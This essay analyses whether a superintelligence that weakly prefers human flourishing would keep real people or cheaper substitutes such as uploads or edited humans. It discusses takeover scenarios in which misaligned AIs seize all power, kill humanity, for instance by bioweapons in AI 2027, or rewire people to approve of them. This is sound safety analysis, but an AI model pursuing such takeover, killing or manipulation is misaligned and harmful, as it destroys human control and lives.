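# Whether an AI's weak preference for human flourishing would be met by cheap substitutes for real people

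## The hope that a superintelligence would care about us a little

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking. Many researchers fear that one could take over the world while pursuing goals its makers never intended. Some people hope that humanity would survive even this, because the AI might still care about us a little and sparing us would take very little of its resources.

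The cheap-substitute argument is a reply to that hope. An AI with only a weak preference about humans, one it would give up perhaps a billionth of its resources to satisfy, has reason to use as few resources on it as possible. The most efficient way to satisfy it is unlikely to involve embodied humans (biological people in the physical world, above all those alive now), because miniature, simulated, edited or simplified humans could satisfy most such preferences with far fewer resources. The AI would therefore use these substitutes, and its weak preference would not help us.

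### Superintelligence and takeover

Scholars usually distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be more capable still, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick, because AI coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering, and better systems could design still better ones, along with better chips and better ways to make them. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow their effect on the economy. AIs can also copy themselves, so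 they might come to outnumber us.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with those its developers meant to give it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research defines a misaligned takeover as one in which AIs act egregiously against their developer's intentions, no other group of humans controls them, and they seize effectively all power. He excludes cases in which AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, and cases in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of power. The hope about weak preferences applies only after such a takeover. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control of their future, which Greenblatt expects to be much less good as a result.

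### Why indifference would be enough to kill us

A misaligned AI need not be hostile. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. In one pessimistic chain, which appears 14 times among 12 speakers, AIs become vastly more capable while pursuing goals unrelated to human welfare, and they acquire resources to achieve those goals. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the AIs displace us.

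In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI with no feelings about humans either way would still have uses for energy. It could burn the biosphere for fuel, or freeze the Earth by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light. An indifferent AI will take anything that yields more than it takes to collect, including the biosphere. This answers the usual objection that the AI could simply go elsewhere because asteroids and other stars hold far more than our planet does, since the AI could use those as well as the Earth. Soares added that people who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them.

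The AI also starts out on Earth. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, point out that the oceans could serve as coolant for computers and the planet as raw material for space probes. Leaving them alone would slow the AI down. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take effort too, since a gap in a swarm of solar collectors would have to follow the planet around its orbit, and the collectors' infrared glow would cook the surface unless the AI aimed it carefully. A superintelligence might be able to do all of this easily and still not do it, just as people can easily afford sugar but hardly anyone keeps the nearest anthill supplied with it.

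Using the biosphere as fuel is the least convincing of these mechanisms. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered Soares in the comments, called that fuel a rounding error and thought it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate as a by-product. Greenblatt has similar outcomes in mind, such as boiled oceans, a dismantled biosphere, and people dying because they mildly get in the way. He is much more hopeful than Soares about how a takeover would end, but he accepts the central claim that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep humans alive.

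People could not count on being useful, either. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that in chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Soares compares our position with that of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the automobile was invented. The horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around, so our survival would depend heavily on whether an AI enjoyed having us around.

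Even then, slight care would protect people from only some of the dangers. Greenblatt thinks a tiny motive to keep humans alive could stop an expanding industry from wiping us out. He doubts it would restrain AIs that could win a takeover or hold on to power afterwards by killing large numbers of people, or AIs whose preferences required killing or altering people.

### How much a billionth is

A superintelligence that cared about us only slightly could still do a great deal for us, because the reachable resources are so large. They include all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever collect. The accelerating expansion of space limits this total, because even light leaving Earth today will never reach some galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside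 it, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

Ord also gives figures for power. All the starlight in the reachable region comes to about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and the Milky Way produces 4 × 10³⁷ watts, so a billionth of the total equals the output of our whole galaxy. That is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ times the 12 trillion or so watts that humanity controls at present. A trillionth would still equal the light of a hundred million Suns. If an AI never left the solar system, a billionth of the Sun's output would still be about twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

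These are upper bounds, and Ord stresses that it is unclear whether any civilisation could come close to them. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, since volume grows with the cube of distance. About 98% of matter is dark matter or thin intergalactic plasma, and may be of no use. The estimates also rest on the standard model of cosmology, which could be wrong about the expansion. Even if all this reduced the estimates by a factor of a million, a billionth of what remained would still be a hundred thousand Suns.

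Each year that an AI delays, about three galaxies move permanently out of its reach, which is about one part in 5 billion of the total. Soares argues that an AI would hurry because of the extra galaxies it could reach, while Christiano considers the loss as a fraction. Soares's argument is stronger for an AI with no interest in us, since it has no reason to lose even one galaxy for our sake. But for an AI with a weak preference for human flourishing, the fraction matters, and even a very faint preference might be enough for it to accept that loss.

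### Where a weak preference might come from

Developers train AI models on human writing and then reward them for helping users. Neither step reliably produces the values developers want, but training may still leave an AI with some concern for people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI absorbs a preference for "free people getting what they want" from its training text, as one preference among millions or billions. Christiano takes such possibilities seriously because preferences seem to form messily. An AI could care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that confidently excludes them all. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, though his figure includes motives that come from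 trade as well as from the AI's own values. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more doubtful. Absorbing preferences from one's surroundings looks to them like a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal ancestry, and they mostly expect that even the right sort of preference would not last once an AI began to reflect on itself and modify its own mind.

An AI might also spare humans for reasons that don't depend on its caring about us. Aliens might pay it to, it might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers reward kindness, or it might follow a theory of rational decision that favours cooperation with distant agents. It might also have an economic stake in what humans produce, a possibility that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explores. The cheap-substitute argument does not cover these reasons.

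### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

Soares wrote his 2023 essay for people who expected an indifferent AI to leave us alone, and he set aside the question of whether an AI might care about us slightly. He said only that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that survives reflection and growing capability, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano replied that the question matters because an AI would gain so little by killing humans that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would outweigh the gain, so the outcome depends on whether it has such a preference. He thought the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people was closer to 50% than to 99%, and that the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs.

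Soares then conceded that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he did not count it as survival if the AI built an optimised facsimile of us. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals, and that similar changes to humanity would replace it with a facsimile. This remark already contains much of the cheap-substitute argument, though Soares was thinking more about improving humans than about saving resources. He and Christiano also disagreed that year about whether AIs would respect what existing people want, a form of care that stand-ins might not satisfy.

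In September 2024, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputed the claim, popular among people who want AI development to speed up, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else. Yudkowsky wrote that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and will not give you $77, which is about the same share of his fortune as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. This argument would fail as a reply to Christiano, and Yudkowsky did not offer it as one. He said explicitly that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

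The 2025 book made the question of substitutes explicit. *Its Favorite Things*, the overview of the relevant online resources, makes two fairly central points: nearly any problem has some solution more efficient than humans, and an AI will probably not care about us even slightly. The closest published statement of the cheap-substitute argument is in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, where Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry and has an odd notion of it that happens to rank humans very highly. People alive today would gain little from this, because the AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer more symmetrical ones, and then store them in whatever way took the least space, much as farmers who wanted eggs did with chickens.

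Symmetry is an easy case, however, because an AI that loves symmetry never cared about people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI which specifically cared about our welfare would be different. The cheap-substitute argument extends their reasoning to that AI, which needs a separate defence, and their discussion of slight care supplies part of it. They expect that even if an AI devoted a millionth or a billionth of the universe to free people getting what they want, its other preferences would distort this one, and it would edit the people it preserved. Or it might decide that it could not spare the physical matter, and so digitise everyone's brain and leave the results to run in a simulated environment. They present these as examples of the many ways to care slightly, not as predictions.

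In notes published that autumn, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He put the chance that a small motive both exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion at around 70%. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the numbers deserve only light weight. He too saw that a minimal motive might save very little of the world as we know it. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads (computer emulations of particular people). Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection. One commenter gave only about a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with preferences that kept humans alive. If some human-related goal did survive, this commenter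 expected it to produce simulated "low fidelity humans" who constantly tell the AI what amazing work it is doing.

The discussion has continued into 2026. John Clark Levin returned to Greenblatt's notes on the forum LessWrong and said they had stimulated a lot of interesting debate. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists critiques of the book by the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and William MacAskill, and another by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In October, Rendall and colleagues warned scholars of international relations that an arms race between the United States and China would increase the danger of losing control to superintelligence.

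## The argument, premise by premise

In steps, the cheap-substitute argument runs as follows:

1. The AI has a weak preference whose object is whatever fits a description of human flourishing that the AI learned in training.
2. Many possible arrangements fit that description.
3. Embodied humans living on Earth are not the cheapest of these arrangements.
4. The AI spends no more on the preference than it must.
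5. Therefore, the AI does not keep embodied humans.

The conclusion is only that this preference gives the AI no reason to keep us alive. Unless the AI has some other reason to spare us, we die as we would under an indifferent AI.

### What each premise rules out

Premise 1 is that the AI wants human flourishing for its own sake. This is a more generous assumption than the ones behind some well-known hopes about AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI that wanted things to be as simple as possible would come to love humans, because we are such good simplifiers. Elon Musk's company xAI plans to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that people generate truths and inspire curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans are only a means in such plans, and a poor one, like the people in *The Matrix* whom machines keep in pods to generate electricity.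 This objection does not apply to the AI in Premise 1, which values human flourishing as an end.

The premise rules out care for the particular people now alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave a numerical example of an AI with such care. The AI loses one unit of value for each living human it kills, gains 10 from whatever humans would do with a star, and gains 1,000 from what it could do with that star itself. It gains nothing from simulated humans. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as it could gain from eight million stars. That is far more than it could gain from the solar system but far less than it could gain from the reachable universe, so the AI would slow its expansion to spare everyone, then give people little beyond what they needed to live.

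A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* described another preference that premise 1 leaves out. An AI with values loosely inspired by human culture might respect the boundaries of any being whose interests count morally. It would have no urge to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone. Replacing those humans with stand-ins would not satisfy this AI either.

Both examples support the reply that the preference may be about these particular people. Greenblatt gives a reason to doubt this. In discussing AIs that might want to harm people, he suggests that an AI that reflected on its values would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the humans who happen to be alive. Benevolent preferences might become less specific in the same way. But this is a guess about how AIs would reflect, and people who reflect on their love for their own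 children do not usually come to love children in general instead.

In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, posted in 2023 as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agreed that a tiny amount of care would be enough for an AI to spare us, provided the care was for us. But, like Soares, he thought that this would be no easier to produce than complete care. If a computer ran Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. Similarly, making a preference weaker does not make it any easier to get its object right.

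The comparison assumes that somebody has to spell out the object of the AI's preference. But a model might learn a good concept of human flourishing from human text without anyone specifying it. Yudkowsky granted that such a model probably understands some things about people, but he saw no obvious way to make the AI's preferences reflect that understanding.

Premise 2 rules out a description so detailed that only people like us, living roughly as we do, could fit it. Yudkowsky and Soares list seven ways an AI might interpret "free people getting what they want", to show how much a short description leaves open. It might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for the destruction of humanity. It might keep people apart to stop them killing each other, or govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. It might count almost all animals equally as people and build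 a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. The list is good evidence that the phrase is vague, but weaker evidence that an AI would replace us. Five of the examples leave actual humans in place, at least to begin with, and treat them badly or foolishly. The other two, the nematode paradise and a digitised humanity, do without embodied humans.

Whether a stand-in qualifies depends on the AI's description of human flourishing, not on what flourishing really is. If that description includes simulated people, a philosopher's argument that they have no experiences and therefore cannot flourish would not protect real people. An AI whose concept of a human included a body, a childhood and a home planet would find few substitutes. Someone who rejects premise 2 can hope that human writing teaches an AI a concept like that, and that the concept survives when the AI optimises for it.

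Premise 3 is that real humans are not the most efficient way to satisfy the AI's preference. Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive by the resources they require. Preserving the Earth takes the most, keeping people's bodies alive in shelters takes less, and keeping people only as uploads takes the least. He thinks that even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while uploads might take more like a trillionth. If this is right, the AI could use fewer resources by keeping the same people alive without their bodies, even before considering miniature or simplified humans.

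Farmers make a similar comparison with livestock, and so far they have kept the animals. As Yudkowsky explained in the Bankless session, cows turn grass into meat, which we cannot yet do ourselves. Natural selection shaped the cow over a very long time, and we cannot yet redesign it from scratch. He expects superintelligences to be better designers than natural selection. Premise 3 relies on this expectation, because an AI that could not design a working substitute would have to use the humans it already had.

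One reply is that keeping real humans would take almost none of an AI's resources. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. This does little to refute premise 3, because substitutes could take even less. It is a stronger objection to premise 4, since an AI might not bother to save so little.

Premise 4 assumes that the AI will not pass up a chance to use less power, even when the difference is small. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would not spare even that much unless it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with the same power. Their AI may not care about us at all, but the reasoning also applies to one that cares slightly. If a substitute for real people satisfied that AI's preference with one gigawatt,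 the AI would have other uses for the remaining 799.

Real agents are often less thorough. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do well at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources but differ from the rest of what they do, partly because of transaction costs. He raises this as a way humans could die, since an AI might slightly want to keep us alive but never get round to it. But such an AI might also never get round to designing miniature humans. Its carelessness could therefore save us if leaving people alone took no special effort, but kill us if it did. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to neglect us in this way, and adds that one running a huge industrial expansion may be better able than we are to attend to small things.

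### Cheaper stand-ins and better ones

Writers on this subject often conflate two arguments. In the resource version, a stand-in satisfies the preference as well as real humans do and uses fewer resources. In the value version, the stand-in satisfies the preference better, so the AI would choose it even if real humans required no resources. The five steps above are the resource version. For the value version, premise 3 would have to be that embodied humans are not the best fit for the AI's description, and premise 4 that the AI chooses the best fit it can get with the resources it is willing to use.

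A little algebra separates the two. Suppose that the AI would give up a share *W* of its resources to satisfy the preference completely. An arrangement *x* satisfies it to a degree *v(x)*, between 0 and 1, and uses a share *c(x)* of the AI's resources. The AI then picks the arrangement with the largest value of *W* × *v(x)* − *c(x)*. If it has to choose between embodied humans *h* and a stand-in *s*, it chooses the stand-in when

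*W* × [*v(s)* − *v(h)*] > *c(s)* − *c(h)*.

In the cost version, *v(s)* equals *v(h)*, so the left side is zero and the AI chooses the stand-in whenever it is cheaper. In the value version, the AI chooses the stand-in even when *c(h)* is zero, as long as the improvement is worth more to the AI than the stand-in costs.

The formula also covers stand-ins that use fewer resources but satisfy the preference less well. Suppose that real humans would take a billionth of the AI's resources and satisfy the preference completely, while uploads would take a trillionth. An AI that would give up at most a hundred-millionth of its resources for complete satisfaction would accept uploads that satisfied the preference up to about 10% less well. If it would give up as much as a millionth, it would accept a shortfall of only about 0.1%. The AI will therefore accept a worse stand-in when its preference is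 weaker, which is a problem for anyone relying on a very weak preference.

In the value version, the weakness of the preference partly protects real humans, because an AI that cares little will also spend little on improvements. Suppose real humans required no resources and satisfied its preference to a degree of 0.9. An AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on complete satisfaction would then spend at most a ten-billionth on a perfect stand-in. A stand-in that needed as few resources as Greenblatt's uploads would still fall within that limit. But the value version has another gap, because if real humans required no resources, the AI could build the better version and keep the originals. The originals would lose out only if the AI made the better version by editing them, or if having unimproved humans around made the result worse by its standards.

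The story of the symmetry-loving AI illustrates both versions. Yudkowsky and Soares first point out that an AI could rearrange a person's atoms into something far more symmetrical. In the value version, the AI clones and engineers humans because ordinary people are not symmetrical enough. In the cost version, it keeps them in farms because free people take up more space without being any more symmetrical.

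Egg farming shows the same two versions. In the cost version, executives who cared mainly about the number of eggs put hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Breeding is closer to the value version. Farmers replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and bred some meat chickens whose breasts grow so large that the birds cannot walk. But a faster layer also makes each egg cheaper, so for someone who wants as many eggs as possible, both versions aim for the most eggs per unit of resources.

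Neither example involves an AI that wants flourishing. A miserable hen still lays eggs, but a miserable human is not flourishing, so premise 1 rules out the human equivalent of a battery cage. Yudkowsky and Soares note that pressure for better farms comes from people who care about the chickens themselves. The comparison with synthetic meat applies better. Startups are trying to make beef without cattle, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect there would be many fewer cows if we were better at rearranging atoms. An AI that wanted flourishing might similarly find a way to produce it without human bodies.

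Editing nature is a purer example of the value version. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even conservation-minded people might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could. If larvae must chew through living flesh, we would at least want them to anaesthetise it. People would make these changes because they would like the edited nature more, not to save money, and an AI might edit humanity for the same reason. Soares's 2023 remark about an optimised facsimile of humanity is another example. His original essay had already set a test that concerns only value, under which we are safe from an AI if it enjoys having us around more than it would enjoy whatever puppets it could build out of our parts.

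A reply that works against one version may fail against the other. Proof that an AI could spare real humans without using any resources would defeat the cost version, but an AI that preferred edited humans would still prefer them. An AI whose description ranked nothing above ordinary people would have no reason to want improved ones, but it might still replace us to save resources. An AI's care for particular people is a good answer to the cost version if a copy of a person is not that person. It helps less with the value version, because the AI could keep every one of us and edit us all. Greenblatt counts some edits as deaths, such as changes made without informed consent that leave a person with wildly different preferences.

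### The stand-ins that writers have imagined

Uploads are the substitutes that most closely resemble us. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a simulation containing everyone's digitised brains, in which the first people who work out how to master their environment become its permanent dictators, ruling an isolated clump of computers until the stars die out. The AI chooses this substitute to save matter, not to improve anybody, and the harm comes from its neglect.

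Other imagined substitutes praise the AI. A reader of Greenblatt's notes predicted low-fidelity simulated humans of this kind, which could use fewer resources than real people and be more enthusiastic. Greenblatt mentions, as an unlikely possibility, an AI that rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it. The rewired people would need as many resources as before, so only the value version of the argument explains why an AI would rewire them.

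The most elaborate case comes from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors published in 2025. In its darker ending, an American and a Chinese superintelligence agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves both their goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds humans too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, and AI 2027 notes in a footnote that this "arguably" means only a few people died. The AI then covers the Earth with datacentres and laboratories. Bioengineered human-like creatures, as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, live among them and sit all day in something like offices, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything.

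The scans preserve something of humanity using few resources, and could one day allow a recreation. Saving resources is a weaker explanation for the creatures, since they have bodies and workplaces, which a simulation presumably wouldn't need. They make more sense as an improvement on real office workers, who would be less enthusiastic. But neither the scans nor the creatures come from a weak preference for human flourishing. According to AI 2027, the creatures satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier American AI whose interests Consensus-1 inherits. Agent-4 mainly wants to do research, gain knowledge and resources, and protect its own power. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects.

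Approval may come up so often because developers train AI models partly on whether people approve of their answers. It is also easier to fake than flourishing, because a being needs much less of a mind to approve of something than to live a good life. A cheap substitute could therefore satisfy a preference for approval but fall well short of satisfying a preference for flourishing, so these examples make the cheap-substitute argument look easier to establish than it is.

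These scenarios are meant as illustrations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would never acquire such a preference, or that events would take some much weirder route. The reader who thought that human-related goals would lead to low-fidelity humans 99% of the time labelled the figure as made up. AI 2027 is less clear, because it presents its scenario as a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy. But it also describes the scenario as one of many possible futures, says its authors are not particularly attached to it, and mentions the creatures in only one sentence near the end. The resemblance between these imagined futures is also weak evidence, because their authors have long shared ideas and workplaces. Larsen, for example, used to do research at Soares and Yudkowsky's institute.

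## Which preferences are met by the cheapest thing

An AI's weak preference about humans can take several forms, and stand-ins are a much greater threat to us under some than under others. The threat depends on how the AI's satisfaction grows as it gets more of what it wants, and on whether plenty of one thing can make up for a lack of another. Economists have studied both questions for ordinary shoppers, and their formulas apply to an AI with little change.

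### Kinds of preference

Suppose that an agent has *n* units of something it wants. A utility function, *u(n)*, expresses its satisfaction as a number.

A satiable preference is one that a finite amount can meet in full, after which more adds nothing. If you are giving a dinner for eight, you want eight chairs. Your utility from *n* chairs is *n*/8 up to eight chairs and stays at 1 after that. An AI that wanted eight billion flourishing humans, and did not care whether there were more, would have a satiable preference.

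A bounded preference has a ceiling on satisfaction. All satiable preferences are bounded, but some bounded preferences are not satiable, because satisfaction keeps rising towards the ceiling without reaching it. Suppose you keep copies of your family photographs, and each copy has an independent, even chance of surviving the next decade. The chance that at least one of *n* copies survives is *u(n)* = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Three copies bring it to 87.5% and ten to 99.9%, and an eleventh still helps slightly. An AI that wanted to be as sure as possible that some humans were flourishing would have a preference like this. It might go on adding safeguards and spare populations long after the first.

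With an unbounded preference, more is always better, and total value has no upper limit. A fundraiser who values every pound equally has the utility function *u(n)* = *n*, where *n* is the number of pounds raised. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness, has the same form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) that, on this view, one more happy mind adds as much value to a stock of ten billion as to a stock of ten.

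A preference is non-substitutable if no amount of another good makes up for the lack of its object. Because this concerns trade-offs rather than amounts, a preference can be both satiable and non-substitutable. Economists have two standard examples. Perfect complements are useful only together, like left and right shoes. With *l* left shoes and *r* right ones, your utility is min(*l*, *r*), so a hundred left shoes are worth nothing without a right one. A lexicographic preference ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first is the same. The parent of a child with a severe peanut allergy might choose restaurants this way, comparing prices only among equally safe ones, so that no discount could make up for a greater risk.

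A weak preference for human flourishing cannot take lexicographic priority over an AI's other goals, because the AI would then devote all its resources to us before devoting any to those goals. But a weak preference can still be for something that has no substitute. Suppose an AI's concept of flourishing requires both a living body and a good life, as perfect complements. A simulated human then scores zero, however good its life, and no number of simulated humans adds up to one real person. The AI could have this concept and still be willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to human flourishing.

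### The least an AI could spend

In consumer theory, the expenditure-minimisation problem is to find the least spending that achieves a given level of satisfaction. If you want 60 grams of protein a day and care about nothing else, and it costs 50p from lentils or £4 from steak, you eat lentils and spend 50p.

For an AI, with *v(x)* and *c(x)* again standing for the satisfaction and the cost of an arrangement *x*, the minimum spending for a level *t* is

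*e(t)* = the smallest *c(x)* among all arrangements with *v(x)* ≥ *t*.

The arrangement that achieves this minimum is the cheapest satisfier at level *t*.

Which option meets a preference with the fewest resources can depend on how fully the preference must be satisfied. Suppose, for illustration, that real humans would take a billionth of the AI's resources and satisfy its preference completely, while stand-ins would take a trillionth and satisfy it to a degree of 0.95. Stand-ins would then take fewer resources for any required level up to 0.95, but only real humans would meet a higher one. The last 5% of satisfaction would take 999 times as many resources as the first 95%.

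Expenditure minimisation does not settle which level the AI will aim for. That depends on what else it could do with the resources. The earlier choice rule takes this into account, because each arrangement *x* leaves the AI only 1 − *c(x)* of its resources for its other goals. With *W* again the share that complete satisfaction is worth to it, the AI keeps real humans *h* rather than a stand-in *s* when

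*W* × [*v(h)* − *v(s)*] > *c(h)* − *c(s)*.

The AI will choose real humans only if the extra satisfaction they provide is worth more to it than the extra resources they require. This rule assumes that the value of the AI's other goals rises in a straight line with resources, but almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a range as small as a billionth.

### When real humans win

If real humans take a billionth of the AI's resources and stand-ins take a trillionth, the difference is 0.999 billionths. Real humans have to satisfy the preference better than stand-ins do by that difference divided by *W*.

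| What complete satisfaction is worth to the AI (*W*) | Margin that real humans need, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| a thousandth of its resources | 0.0001 |
| a millionth | 0.1 |
| a hundred-millionth | 10 |
| two billionths | 50 |
| a billionth | 99.9 |
| a ten-billionth | more than 100, so they cannot win |

If the preference has a weight of a millionth, an AI that found stand-ins even slightly unconvincing would keep real humans. At a billionth, it would choose stand-ins even if they satisfied the preference to a degree of just 0.001. Even without stand-ins, it would gain nothing on balance by keeping real humans at that weight, since the resources needed would be worth exactly as much to it as the humans.

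If the AI would give between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources to satisfy the preference, it would build good stand-ins but wouldn't keep us. Below a trillionth, it would build nothing. If the preference is non-substitutable, stand-ins don't compete with real humans, because *v(s)* is zero, but we still die, without being replaced, unless the AI finds real humans worth a billionth of its resources.

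So the strength of the preference matters a great deal. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that an AI that took over would have "large amounts" of motivation to keep humans alive, by which he means more than a thousandth. At that strength, real humans would need to be better than stand-ins by only one part in a million. But in the value version of the argument they are worse, so a larger *W* only weakens our position.

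### When more is always better

An unbounded preference for humans can never be completely satisfied, so *W* is undefined. Suppose instead that an AI with this preference sets aside a fixed amount of resources *B* for human-like beings and wants as many of them as possible. If each one takes *k* resources, the AI gets *B*/*k* of them, so it will choose whatever kind has the lowest *k*.

Suppose the illustrative resource requirements are for eight billion people and scale in proportion to population. A billionth of the AI's resources would then support eight billion embodied humans or eight trillion uploads. The AI would choose embodied humans only if it counted an upload as less than a thousandth of a person. The true ratio of uploads to embodied humans could be far higher. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the reachable stars could support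 roughly 10³⁵ biological human lives or 10⁵⁸ digital human minds. On those figures, the AI would choose biological humans only if it valued one biological life more than 10²³ digital minds.

An AI with a satiable preference saves less than a billionth of its resources by replacing us with stand-ins, and a careless one might not bother. An AI with an unbounded preference uses its whole budget whether it chooses real people or stand-ins, and it chooses stand-ins because it gets a thousand times as many. In this case the argument doesn't need premise 4, that the AI uses no more resources than it must, and replying that we would need almost none doesn't answer it.

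Diminishing returns do not change the AI's choice if people and uploads count towards the same total, but they do if it values variety. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of the number of embodied humans plus the square root of the number of uploads, and an upload takes a thousandth of the resources an embodied human does. The AI would then do best to use about a thousandth of its budget for embodied humans. With a budget of a billionth of its resources, it would keep about eight million of us alive, alongside nearly eight trillion uploads.

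### Two ways of caring a little

So far *W* has been a share of the AI's resources, but people who say an AI might care about us a little do not always have a share in mind. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes called it a fallacy to go from "slight caring" to a slight percentage of resources. Suppose the AI must give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve the Earth. That galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and the AI could do a great deal with them. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just eats peaches instead of filling 1% of the pantry with apples.

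The two meanings diverge as the AI gains resources. Suppose that the value of its other goals rises in proportion to its resources, and that human flourishing is worth a fixed amount to it, equal to what it could do with one star. If the solar system were all it could ever have, it would give up everything for us. But with the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars that Ord estimates are reachable, *W* would be at most 10⁻²¹, a billion times too small to justify stand-ins that use a trillionth of its resources. The AI would then keep neither us nor the stand-ins, even though it cared about us as much as before.

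If the AI's other goals have diminishing returns, *W* need not shrink like this. With logarithmic utility, for example, each doubling of resources adds the same value, so losing a billionth of them matters equally to an AI with one star and an AI with 10²³ stars. The commenter thought Greenblatt was implicitly relying on something like this.

Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call the peaches and apples a case of "slight preferences", and he agreed that an AI could prefer our survival and still have that preference outweighed by the galaxies it would have to give up.

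This clears his argument of the fallacy, but it makes the probability harder to defend. His 85% chance of at least a small motive has to be the chance that an AI would devote a fixed share of vast resources to satisfying it. Evidence that a model would rather have humans around, other things being equal, does not establish this. To show how such evidence might mislead, the commenter described a language model playing a game in which it replaces galaxies with things it likes, including a preserved Earth. It picks each option with a probability that depends on how much it likes that option. The Earth has some chance if a single quick choice settles the matter, but if the model has to carry out a plan with many steps, it can switch to another option at each one. With a 1% chance of sticking with the Earth at each step, the chance of doing so for three steps would be one in a million.

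People also disagree about which way of caring is more natural. The commenter thought that caring in proportion to wealth describes humans and minds that work like a parliament of competing parts, but fits ordinary reinforcement-learning agents badly. Another commenter compared it to human scope insensitivity, our habit of responding more to a problem's existence than to its size, and argued that a superintelligence with the same habit would lose many of its general capabilities. Greenblatt pointed out that humans often do care in this way. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or wipe out an alien species for its resources when leaving it alone would mean giving up so little.

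Greenblatt's examples are persuasive about humans, but they involve a different preference from the one in premise 1. People would refuse to kill the aliens because of what it would do to those aliens, not because they want the universe to contain some aliens or other. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would end up not caring at all about keeping humans alive. An AI that merely wants flourishing humans to exist has a preference of this kind. If his examples are a good guide, the care most likely to keep pace with an AI's resources is care for particular individuals, which stand-ins would not satisfy, and an AI with the preference in premise 1 might not be willing to use the resources needed even for stand-ins.

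A preference about arrangements can keep pace with wealth, however, if it multiplies the value of everything else. Bostrom proposed a utility function of this kind, which is essentially

*U* = *U₁* × (1 + *γU₂*).

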